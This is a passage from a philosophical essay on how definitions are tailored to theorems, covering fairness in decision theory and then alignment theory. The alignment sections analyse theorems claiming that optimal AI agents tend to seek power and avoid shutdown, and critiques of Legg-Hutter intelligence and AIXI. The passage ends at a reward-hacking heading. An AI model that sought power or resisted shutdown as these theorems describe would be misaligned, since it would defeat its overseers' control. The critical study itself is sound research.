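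Demski also disagrees with Wentworth's idea that researchers should look for "True Names", definitions that hold up under any amount of optimisation pressure. He gives the example of a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of some ordinary range of actions instead of choosing the one with the highest score. Suppose one ordinary action in 100,000 would be disastrous. Even if all the disastrous actions are in the top tenth, a system that picks from that tenth has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If it picks from the top 1 in 100,000, every action it might choose could be disastrous, so the guarantee is worthless. The definition fails under enough pressure, but its users can calculate how much pressure is too much for it.

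### Testing a tailored definition

Each of these uses can go wrong in its own way, so the same checks don't apply equally to all of them.

| Use | Name | Non-trivial instance | Purpose to disclose | Further consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-generated definition | describes the condition, not the result | needed | the step of the proof that requires it | needed to claim that it is natural |
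| Local abbreviation | any, if it stays inside the proof | not needed | the proof itself | not needed |
| One-sided definition | warns of the possible error | needed on the side with the guarantee | which error the user can accept | helpful |
| Working definition | marked as provisional | needed | what a counterexample would change | stated in advance, so that others can test it |

A neutral name makes it harder to assume more than the definition supports. "Uniformly convergent" describes the condition. If Seidel's successors had called it "continuity-preserving", readers might have assumed that sequences without it never have continuous limits. "Measurable" is a worse name because it suggests that other sets have no measure at all, although the outer measure gives each of them a value. In *Is there any good AI alignment research that you don't classify as deconfusion?*, Adam Shimi openly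 labels his account of deconfusion as provisional, warning that it "hasn't paid enough rent yet" to count as a definition.

A non-trivial example shows that a definition is not vacuous, and even Carathéodory's condition needs this check. Suppose an outer measure on a two-point space is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. Splitting the space into its two points gives 1 + 1 instead of 1, so only the empty set and the whole space are measurable. For length, the proof of the extension theorem rules this out by showing that every interval is measurable.

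One example isn't enough to check a very large definition. Paulson (2025), in *The concept of definition*, discusses schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. A student needed a 56-page master's dissertation to define them in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. Paulson recommends checking such a definition by developing a theory of its basic properties, since a mistake is likely to make some expected property unprovable.

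Disclosing a definition's purpose lets readers judge which of its faults matter. Mathematicians often don't disclose it. Werndl found that textbooks on ergodic theory frequently give no justification for their definitions, and she would like authors to be more explicit. Currie similarly points out that complicated conditions seem arbitrary to students who don't know which counterexamples led to them. With a short note such as "we need one n for all x, because the proof chooses n first", readers would know why uniform convergence is defined as it is, and that nobody has claimed it is necessary.

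The hardest check is to find a significant consequence that played no part in choosing the definition. The consequence must be significant because every theorem has infinitely many consequences, including trivial ones such as Tappenden's example that A implies "A and A". He suggests that a consequence is significant if it helps to answer questions about why something is true. Werndl adds that neat connections with other concepts can support a definition but are not enough to justify it if there is no other reason to study it. The result about areas is good evidence for uniform convergence because people who calculate areas need it whether or not they care about continuity. Carathéodory's condition has similar support, since Felix Hausdorff used it a few years later to measure sets whose dimension is not a whole number, for which ordinary length and area give no useful comparison.

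## Decision theory: which problems are fair?

Hausdorff's use of Carathéodory's condition was good evidence for it because he was working on a different problem. Theories of rational choice rarely get that kind of support. Philosophers mostly compare these theories by asking how well someone who followed each one would do in invented problems, so a theory's success depends on which problems count. Writers on each side say that only "fair" problems should count, but they tend to interpret fairness in a way that favours their own theory.

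The best-known invented problem is Newcomb's, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

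People who take only box B ("one-boxers") average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both ("two-boxers") average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Three theories treat these figures differently:

- Evidential decision theory: choose the action that you would be happiest to learn you had taken. One-boxing is good news about what is in box B, so you should take one box.
- Causal decision theory: choose the action with the best expected effects. If q is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, since your choice can't change what is already in the box.
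- Functional decision theory: choose as if you were setting the output of the mathematical function that your reasoning computes. The predictor's model of you computes the same function, so a different output would have meant a different prediction. You should take one box.

The evidential and functional theories disagree about another problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to you, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, smokers average $11,000 and the others $990,000, as in Newcomb's problem. Followers of evidential theory don't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Followers of causal theory smoke. So do followers of functional theory, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction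 of anyone's decision.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded in 1978 that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich.

If 990 of 1,000 one-boxers and ten of 1,000 two-boxers find box B full, those one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and those two-boxers get $1,001,000 each. The other ten one-boxers find it empty and get nothing, while the other 990 two-boxers get $1,000 each. Two-boxers therefore do better than one-boxers who had the same opportunity, and do worse overall only because fewer of them had the chance to get a million. This comparison is fair if we should hold the contents of the box fixed, which the two sides dispute.

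Lewis hoped to show that everyone should accept the moral about rewarding irrationality, whatever they think rationality is, but he found that evidential theorists can reject it. Suppose the predictor announces that she will fill box B only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers can expect a million, so one-boxing is good news and therefore rational, which is a contradiction. The same happens if the irrational choice is two-boxing. If the choices are tied, neither is irrational and the box is always empty, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000 and they aren't tied. So no predictor can convincingly announce such a policy. Lewis concluded that the argument was "a standoff".

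Philosophers have continued to argue about which comparison is fair. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer says that wealth is evidence of rationality if people repeatedly face the same choice and make it the same way. The two-boxer objects that this compares people who had different opportunities. Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) defends Lewis's view that the argument doesn't settle the matter.

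In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own initiative, but a hidden device would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of what opportunities she lacks can't defend two-boxing by appealing to missing opportunities.

### Prizes for following a theory

Some restriction on the problems is necessary, because for any decision theory it is easy to invent a problem on which its followers do badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. If a mind reader gave $1,000,000 to everyone who followed this theory and nothing to anyone else, nobody would think better of the theory. A definition of fairness should exclude problems that reward people for following a particular theory, or computer programs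 for running a particular algorithm.

In 2010 Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of problem. In the first, the outcome depends only on the action someone performs. In the second, it depends on their decision, which can also affect the outcome because other people predict it. If only the first kind is fair, the alphabetical prize is unfair, because two people can perform the same action and get different amounts. Newcomb's problem is also unfair, since someone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 or $1,001,000 depending on the prediction. That definition of fairness suits causal theorists. If the second kind is fair too, the alphabetical prize is still unfair, because it depends on how people reach their decisions, but Newcomb's problem becomes fair, because the outcome doesn't depend on why someone takes one box.

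Yudkowsky and Soares later called a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs and the outcome "depends only on" what the agent does in that problem. This excludes a problem in which a mind reader gives money to anyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They know of no problem that is fair by this definition in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival.

This definition sensibly distinguishes rewarding a theory from rewarding an action. Suppose a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to press button A, and pressing button Z pays $1,000. This is Newcomb's problem with different labels. Followers of alphabetical theory and one-boxers both do well, but of these two groups, only followers of alphabetical theory do badly when somebody swaps the labels.

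A prize or penalty for following a theory can look like one for an action. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Fiona follows functional decision theory, and someone punishes anybody who takes the same action as a copy of her. If the action is pressing one of two buttons, the punishment depends only on which button you press and which one the copy pressed. But Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is intuitively unfair and would rather compare Fiona's result with that of a causal decision theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They admit that they have no principled, general way to find the counterpart of an unfair problem, and they don't claim to have formalised fairness.

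This gap makes counterexamples hard to judge. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which includes comments from his referee's report on their paper, gives an example. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If that theory advised against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. He therefore has children and is miserable if he follows functional theory, but with the same father he would be childless and happier if he followed causal theory.

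One defender of functional theory replied that in a fair version each man's father would follow the same theory as his son. Followers of causal theory would then be unlikely to exist. The reply is consistent with how Yudkowsky and Soares treat Fiona's copy, since Schwarz's story also mentions functional theory by name. But without a general rule for finding the fair version of a problem, the reply is hard to distinguish from Lakatos's monster-barring, because the defender has a reason to look for a fairer version only when their own theory has lost.

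### The charge of tailoring

Schwarz's main complaint about the definition is that "depends only on" can mean several things. If an outcome depends on an action whenever the action is evidence about it, Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem are both fair. On the averages given above, people who take one box and don't smoke do best, as evidential theory advises. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because its outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser can't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which functional theory does better in many fair problems, but he called that reading "very special and peculiar" and "tailored to FDT".

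MacAskill made a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He thought that doing best on a class of problems is weak support for a theory if nobody can define the class or say why it is interesting. He also thought that comparing the theories this way begged the question. Followers of all three theories maximise expected utility as they understand it, so each will say that their own choice does best in the standard problems.

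Yudkowsky and Soares had used the same argument against causal theorists, who say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it gives $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that every theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what we hold fixed when we imagine a different action. If we hold fixed the link between decision and prediction, switching to two boxes makes people poorer. They concluded that dominance couldn't be a neutral test. By the same reasoning, fairness can't be a neutral test either if it depends on what we hold fixed.

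Functional theory also leaves an important part of that question open. Its followers must imagine that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of the theory, acknowledges that a full account needs a theory of such suppositions. MacAskill called functional theory "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". He also gives the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like your reasoning, so under functional theory you should apparently take both boxes. Whether Newcomb's problem is fair then depends on how the predictor works, which the usual story doesn't specify.

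Defenders can reply that there are reasons to accept the definition of fairness that don't depend on functional decision theory. Their simplest argument is that any theory loses if somebody punishes its followers, so everyone needs to exclude such problems. This is true, and it supports excluding problems that reward or punish agents for following a particular theory, but it doesn't show that Newcomb's problem should count as fair.

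Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people control what they do, even if they don't control which decision procedure they use, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Causal theorists would reply that by the time people choose, they can no longer influence what the predictor expected.

A better argument is that the two problems differ even by causal theorists' own standards. Given the chance, a causal theorist would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes a prediction, because this would cause the box to be full. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this wouldn't affect whether she has the lesion. So Yudkowsky and Soares didn't invent the difference to help their theory.

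However, the argument supports too much. If someone announced a large enough prize for followers of alphabetical theory, a causal theorist would also accept a chance to become one before the mind reader arrived. We could exclude this case by allowing people to bind themselves only to actions and not to theories, but the argument was supposed to justify that very distinction.

People can also agree about what to do in advance and disagree about what to do later. MacAskill suggests that causal theorists should assess both actions and kinds of people by their effects. They can then say, for example, that it is best to be a cooperative person even if a particular act of cooperation is a mistake. If so, the argument from binding oneself shows that Newcomb's problem is a fair test of what sort of person to be, but not of which action is rational once the boxes are full.

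### Judging a choice before or after the prediction

The same disagreement explains why people react differently to MacAskill's bomb example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

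Functional decision theory tells you to take the left box. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that if you know what every action will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result. But if a trillion trillion people would all take the left box even after seeing a bomb in it, only about one of them would see a bomb, and the rest would keep their $100. People who would take the right box almost always lose $100. Judged before the prediction, the policy of taking the left box is better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

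Abram Demski defended this way of judging in his comments on MacAskill's essay. He proposed that every decision problem should include a well-specified way that people come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does over everything that could happen to them. MacAskill had objected that earlier probabilities can be out of date. For example, if you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what people learn. Even by the earlier probabilities, "choose whichever you turn out to like" is better than "always choose avocado".

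Demski's rule answers the charge of tailoring better than the original definition does, because it applies to every theory and requires information that a good problem should contain anyway. It would also have helped with Schwarz's example, where we need to know how the people being compared came to have fathers who followed functional theory. But it doesn't explain why someone who can already see the bomb should judge by the earlier probabilities. In a comment on his essay, Schwarz preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He thought selfish followers of causal theory would generally do better on that test, but admitted that he couldn't prove his test was more adequate.

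Choosing between these tests is easier when the purpose is to design an agent. A designer can ask which problems the agent will probably face and how it will come to face them, then choose the design that does best on average. Unfair problems don't have to be excluded, because if many people would punish agents that follow functional decision theory, that is a good reason not to build such an agent. This method doesn't show that one theory is best in every environment. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a real agent would probably look like none of the three theories, because their calculations take too long.

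### Pseudocausality

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed a condition on problems based on ideas about learning. Her theory, infra-Bayesianism, is for agents too uncertain to settle on one probability distribution. Such an agent considers a set of distributions and chooses the policy (a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise) that does best in the worst case.

Kosoy calls a problem pseudocausal if the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability 0. More exactly, let P_π be the probability distribution over what happens if the agent has policy π. The problem is pseudocausal if, for any two policies π and ρ, P_π = P_ρ whenever an agent with policy π is certain to act as ρ requires in every situation it meets.

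The ordinary version of Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal, but it stops being so if box B is transparent too and a perfect predictor fills it only if you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. Everyone takes both boxes if box B is empty. People who would also take both if it was full never see it full, so they get $1,000. People who would take only a full box B always find it full and get $1,000,000. The two groups would act the same way if box B was empty, so the difference in outcome depends on a decision that the two-boxers never get to make.

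If the predictor also fills the box by mistake for 1% of two-boxers, the problem becomes pseudocausal, because two-boxers now sometimes see a full box. Two-boxers average $11,000, and one-boxers still get $1,000,000.

Kosoy imposes the condition because an agent has to learn what kind of problem it faces. An agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis should reject that hypothesis and stop following the policy that suited it. With a perfect predictor, an agent that intends to take both boxes finds box B empty every time. It never sees what happens when it takes box B alone and the box is full, so it can't learn from experience that its intention keeps the box empty.

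This reason doesn't refer to Newcomb's problem or to which choice is rational. It also has a drawback for Kosoy's side of the debate, because it excludes the perfect version of the transparent problem, in which functional theory does better than its rivals. In work she presented in 2025, Kosoy stated a theorem that her theory and functional theory recommend the same policies if a problem repeats often enough and meets a condition slightly weaker than pseudocausality. The condition is that no inferior policy looks exactly like the best one in everything that happens.

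The support is weakened because pseudocausality, Kosoy's weaker condition, itself treats an impossible situation differently from an extremely improbable one. MacAskill's bomb problem passes because the predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, but it would fail if the predictor were never wrong. Kosoy notes that problems closer to failing the condition need more repetitions before her theorem applies. This makes the difference less abrupt, but the theorem then has little bearing on a bomb that you will face only once.

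Kosoy has also said that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a different version of her theory. An agent that followed this version would take one box in a repeated version of the transparent problem. A condition that has to change when the theory changes doesn't look independent of it. In her 2025 comparison, Kosoy used functional theory as the standard for correct answers even though she thinks it is not well defined. She later proposed a different standard, which asks whether people who follow a theory could do better by binding themselves in advance. This avoids relying on a theory that isn't well defined, but causal theorists have already objected to judging a choice by what one would have wanted earlier.

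Another critic complained that infra-Bayesianism gets the right answer to Newcomb's problem only because that answer is built in. An earlier method assigned infinite utility to any case in which the predictor was wrong, so an agent that cared about the worst case would ignore those cases. The critic asked why one shouldn't just cross them out. Kosoy answered that newer versions don't need the infinite utility, and that what matters is whether an agent can learn to do well in repeated problems of this type. Her answer is reasonable, because a result about learning goes beyond the answer that was built in. But it supports pseudocausality only as a condition on what agents can learn, which is narrower than a definition of fairness.

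### Ratifiability

A theorist can respond to a problem by disputing whether it may fairly count against a theory, or by changing the theory so that it gives a different answer. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of evidential theory, changed it in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* by requiring that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that once you have decided on it, no other option looks better. Causal theorists can use the same requirement. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz assumes that they should accept a choice only if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that they have chosen it.

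Jeffrey's idea was to separate deciding on an action from performing it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees your decision, but not a last-minute slip in carrying it out. The expected amounts are then as follows:

| Decision | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Whichever choice you have decided on, taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more than taking only box B, so two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing isn't. Evidential theory with this requirement therefore recommends two-boxing.

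The requirement has some independent appeal, because it seems irrational to make a decision that you would want to change as soon as you had made it. Game theorists use a similar idea when they look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

But this result depends on whether the predictor can foresee slips. If she predicts them as well as she predicts decisions, someone who decides to take one box and then takes both can expect only $11,000, because she will probably have foreseen the slip and left box B empty. Only one-boxing is then ratifiable. To get Jeffrey's answer, we have to hold the prediction fixed while changing the action, as causal theorists do. The original story leaves open whether the predictor foresees slips, and wanting to recommend two-boxing is not a reason to assume that she doesn't.

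Death in Damascus, a problem Gibbard and Harper made famous, shows a drawback the requirement can have. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death always predicts where people will be. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000.

If the man decides to stay, Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth nothing and fleeing would be worth $999,000. If he decides to flee, Death will be in Aleppo, so fleeing costs him $1,000 and staying would be worth $1,000,000. Whatever he decides, the other option looks better, so neither is ratifiable. Ordinary evidential theory recommends staying in Damascus, because he will die wherever he goes and staying saves him $1,000. Functional theory recommends the same. Jeffrey's requirement, if applied strictly, would rule out evidential theory's good answer.

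One repair is to let the man remain undecided. Let p be his probability of staying. If he treats Death's location as independent of where he finally goes, staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when p is 0.5005, so at that probability he has no reason to change his mind. James Joyce defends a procedure that leads to this result. Game theorists do something similar when a game's only equilibria require players to choose at random.

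Yudkowsky and Soares object that this makes the man undervalue a real chance of escape. Suppose he can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would give him a 50% chance of survival, with an expected value of $499,500 after allowing for the cost of fleeing half the time. But in his undecided state he already values either option at $499,500, so he won't pay the dollar, even though he knows he will certainly die without the coin. Allowing indecision doesn't always help, either. Schwarz notes that some problems have no ratifiable action and no stable state of indecision, and he wasn't sure what to say about them.

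*Egan and Agents* proposes a different modification of evidential theory. Under it, people look for a feature of the situation that matters to them and is correlated with their action but not caused by it. They then hold that feature fixed and see whether evidential theory was misleading them. In Newcomb's problem, the feature is what's in box B, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. This test has a clearer purpose than a bare exception for Newcomb's problem. But it relies on knowing what an action causes, and evidential theory was originally attractive because it didn't use causes.

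Jeffrey himself later gave up ratifiability as a solution. He came to think that Newcomb's problem isn't a real decision problem, because someone who knows that their action is so strongly correlated with what is already in the box can't regard themselves as choosing freely. That would remove the problem without changing the theory. Causal theorists who call the problem unfair also set it aside, but they still think that people who face it have a choice and should take both boxes.

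## Alignment theory: power-seeking, universal intelligence and reward hacking

Anyone who tests a decision theory has to choose which problems count. Alignment researchers make a similar choice when they define a property of AI systems by averaging or comparing over a large class, such as all the goals a system might have, environments it might face or ways it might behave. They have proved striking theorems with such definitions, but how much we can learn from them depends on what the class includes and how much weight each member gets.

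### Power as average best reward

Many researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power, because money, computers and staying switched on would help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to turn it into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between finitely many states by choosing actions, and each state has a reward. A policy assigns an action to each state. The value of a reward is multiplied by the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed.

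Let V*(s, γ) be the greatest total discounted reward that any policy can get starting from state s, given a reward function R. The power of s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

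Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, where there is one end state, A, or right, where it can choose between two, B and C. It stays forever in the end state it reaches. The rewards of the three end states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and we ignore the rewards along the way. The best the agent can get on the left is A's reward, which averages 1/2. The best it can get on the right is the larger of B's and C's rewards, which averages 2/3. These averages are the powers of the two branches. Going right is optimal unless A has the highest reward, so it is optimal with probability 2/3.

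The two figures of 2/3 agree because A's reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any number in that range equals that number. With other distributions, the branch with more power can be less likely to be optimal. If A's reward is always 0.69, the left branch has more power, 0.69 against about 0.67, but going right is optimal about 52% of the time. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

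### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, without assuming that rewards are uniformly distributed. If A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six assignments. A gets the 3 in two of them, so going right is better in the other four.

More generally, if the options in one direction include a relabelled copy of the options in the other, at least as many reassignments favour the first direction as favour the second. The proof pairs each assignment that favours going left with one that favours going right by swapping the rewards of A and B, which gives B the highest reward whenever A had it.

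Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they model as a state the agent can never leave. If there are a thousand other end states and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one of every 1,001 reassignments of the rewards. They conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Likewise, most reward functions on the states of Pac-Man favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

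The count gives every reassignment equal weight. If a designer makes A the most rewarding state, the agent goes left, even though four of the six assignments would have sent it right. If B and C always have the same reward because they are copies of one room, the second copy adds nothing, so the right branch has a power of only 1/2 and is better only half the time.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that shutdown has more power than any other state under one distribution. They also accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

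### What the theorems say about real systems

In a 2024 essay, Turner warned alignment researchers about suggestive names, a warning close to McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics. We can apply McDermott's test to Turner's own formula by replacing "power" with "average best reward". The claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals then becomes nearly empty, since the formula already averages over goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), objected that some definitions make it "tautological that power would be instrumentally valuable to have", though he was discussing a slightly different definition.

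The theorems still have some content after the renaming, because they connect average best reward with the number of options. But they contain nothing about one agent taking control from another. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

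This gap is the first of three objections that Thorstad (2026) makes to the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to explain why a system that already wanted that much power would be hard to stop, but not why it would want it. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that an agent that likes to keep its options open may have a reason not to disempower people, because doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

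His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If there are 98 of these states on the left of the fork and still two end states on the right, going left is optimal with probability 98/100. If the theorems are a guide to behaviour, designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict whether an agent would accept shutdown.

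A defender can reply that most goals are about the outside world. An agent with such a goal would be indifferent between sheep-counting states, but not between many of the outcomes it could bring about by staying switched on. This is a plausible reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, but it depends on what the goals are about rather than on how many states the modeller drew. Dependence on the modeller's choices is also a weakness of Halpern's definition of causation, whose answers vary with the choice of variables.

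Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reassignments of them. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down even if most reassignments of its values would make it resist. The number of such reassignments matters only if training could easily have produced those other values, and the theorems are not about training.

Turner's later work addresses another objection, that real systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Suppose the agent at the fork picks each end state with a probability proportional to its reward. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, it goes right with probability 5/6, 4/6 or 3/6, depending on which reward A has. Going right is therefore more likely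 than going left in four of the six assignments and equally likely in the other two, even though the agent often chooses poorly. The argument no longer assumes optimality, but it still relies on counting reward assignments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking only "for most parameter settings of the reward function", and only insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on.

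Tarsney defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. He compares the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can still choose from after each action. If one action leaves open every lottery that another does, and more, no utility function makes the second action better, so the argument doesn't need to count utility functions. The argument applies to survival if a surviving agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. It also applies to free information, which an agent can always ignore.

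The drawback is that real choices almost always close off something. Even the fork isn't covered, because A is not available on the right. To cover it, Tarsney has to allow relabelling, as Turner and colleagues do, which weakens the conclusion. In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down gives more power in the relabelled sense. But compared with the upper lottery, both lower lotteries only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so going down is better exactly when the agent prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. An agent with random goals does so half the time.

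Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but may not predict much, since many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects it to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The intelligence of a policy π is

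Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where the sum is over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward that π gets in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simple environments count for more.

The length of a program depends on the language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose that in one environment pressing a red button gives a reward of 1 forever and pressing a blue one gives 0, and that in another environment the rewards are swapped. If the shortest programs for these environments have 5 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024, and a policy of pressing red does much better across the two than pressing blue. On a reference machine that swaps the program lengths, pressing blue does better.

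The choice of machine hardly matters for some purposes, such as predicting a sequence of digits. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This adds at most a fixed number of prediction errors, which is negligible over a long enough sequence. The choice matters more for an agent, because one bad action can have permanent effects and the agent never sees what its other actions would have led to.

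Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can be using AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward with the same kind of weights. AIXI has the highest possible intelligence if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this result "not surprising", because the measure is defined by the quantity that AIXI maximises.

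To make AIXI behave stupidly, Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and add an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from that policy, then gives a reward of 0 forever. They choose a universal Turing machine that gives this environment a large weight. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it gets no evidence against this environment, so the weight never falls. If the weight is 1/(1 + ε), departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, AIXI keeps doing nothing unless it expects doing nothing to earn less than about 0.01.

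So AIXI with one universal Turing machine can score almost as low as possible on an intelligence measure that uses another. Changing only the measure can have the same effect, if nearly all the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible.

If the agent cares only about its first m steps, one machine can make all policies equally intelligent. This machine uses the first m bits of each program as a key, as in a one-time pad, and flips the agent's actions wherever the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so on average the agent's actions have no effect on what it sees.

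Such machines are difficult to exclude in a principled way, although Legg and Hutter's defenders can say that nobody would choose them, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. One could require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one, but with ε = 0.001, the machine that threatens AIXI needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary program. Requiring short translations in the other direction as well limits the bias, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by deriving a probability distribution from how easily machines simulate one another, but found that the distribution he needed doesn't exist.

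The reference machine is therefore an open choice, and it can determine the whole ranking. Martin-Löf's definition of randomness also involves programs, but the choice of machine doesn't affect which sequences are random, because the definition allows for an arbitrary constant. Someone who fixes a machine before seeing the agents can still use Υ as a benchmark, but they can't claim that the idea of achieving goals in many environments justifies the resulting ranking.

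### An optimality that every policy has

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This result holds for every reference machine, so it seems to avoid the problem.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy is at least as good in every environment and better in some. If a policy σ does better than π in some environment, the two must act differently after some sequence of events. Another environment produces that sequence and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does, and 0 forever to any other agent. In that environment π does better than σ, so σ is not at least as good as π everywhere. Pareto optimality is therefore vacuous for this class, and Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto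 optimal gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing.

Excluding complicated environments wouldn't help, because the environment in the proof is very simple. One would instead have to exclude environments that reward arbitrary actions, which resembles the search for "fair" problems in decision theory.

Another criterion, weak asymptotic optimality, requires an agent's average shortfall from the best achievable reward to approach zero. An agent called BayesExp meets it with any reference machine, while AIXI doesn't. But Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good criterion. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, since it then does as well as anything could from inside the trap. BayesExp also has to explore so much that it takes actions it expects to lose it a great deal of reward.

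### Reward hacking over all policies

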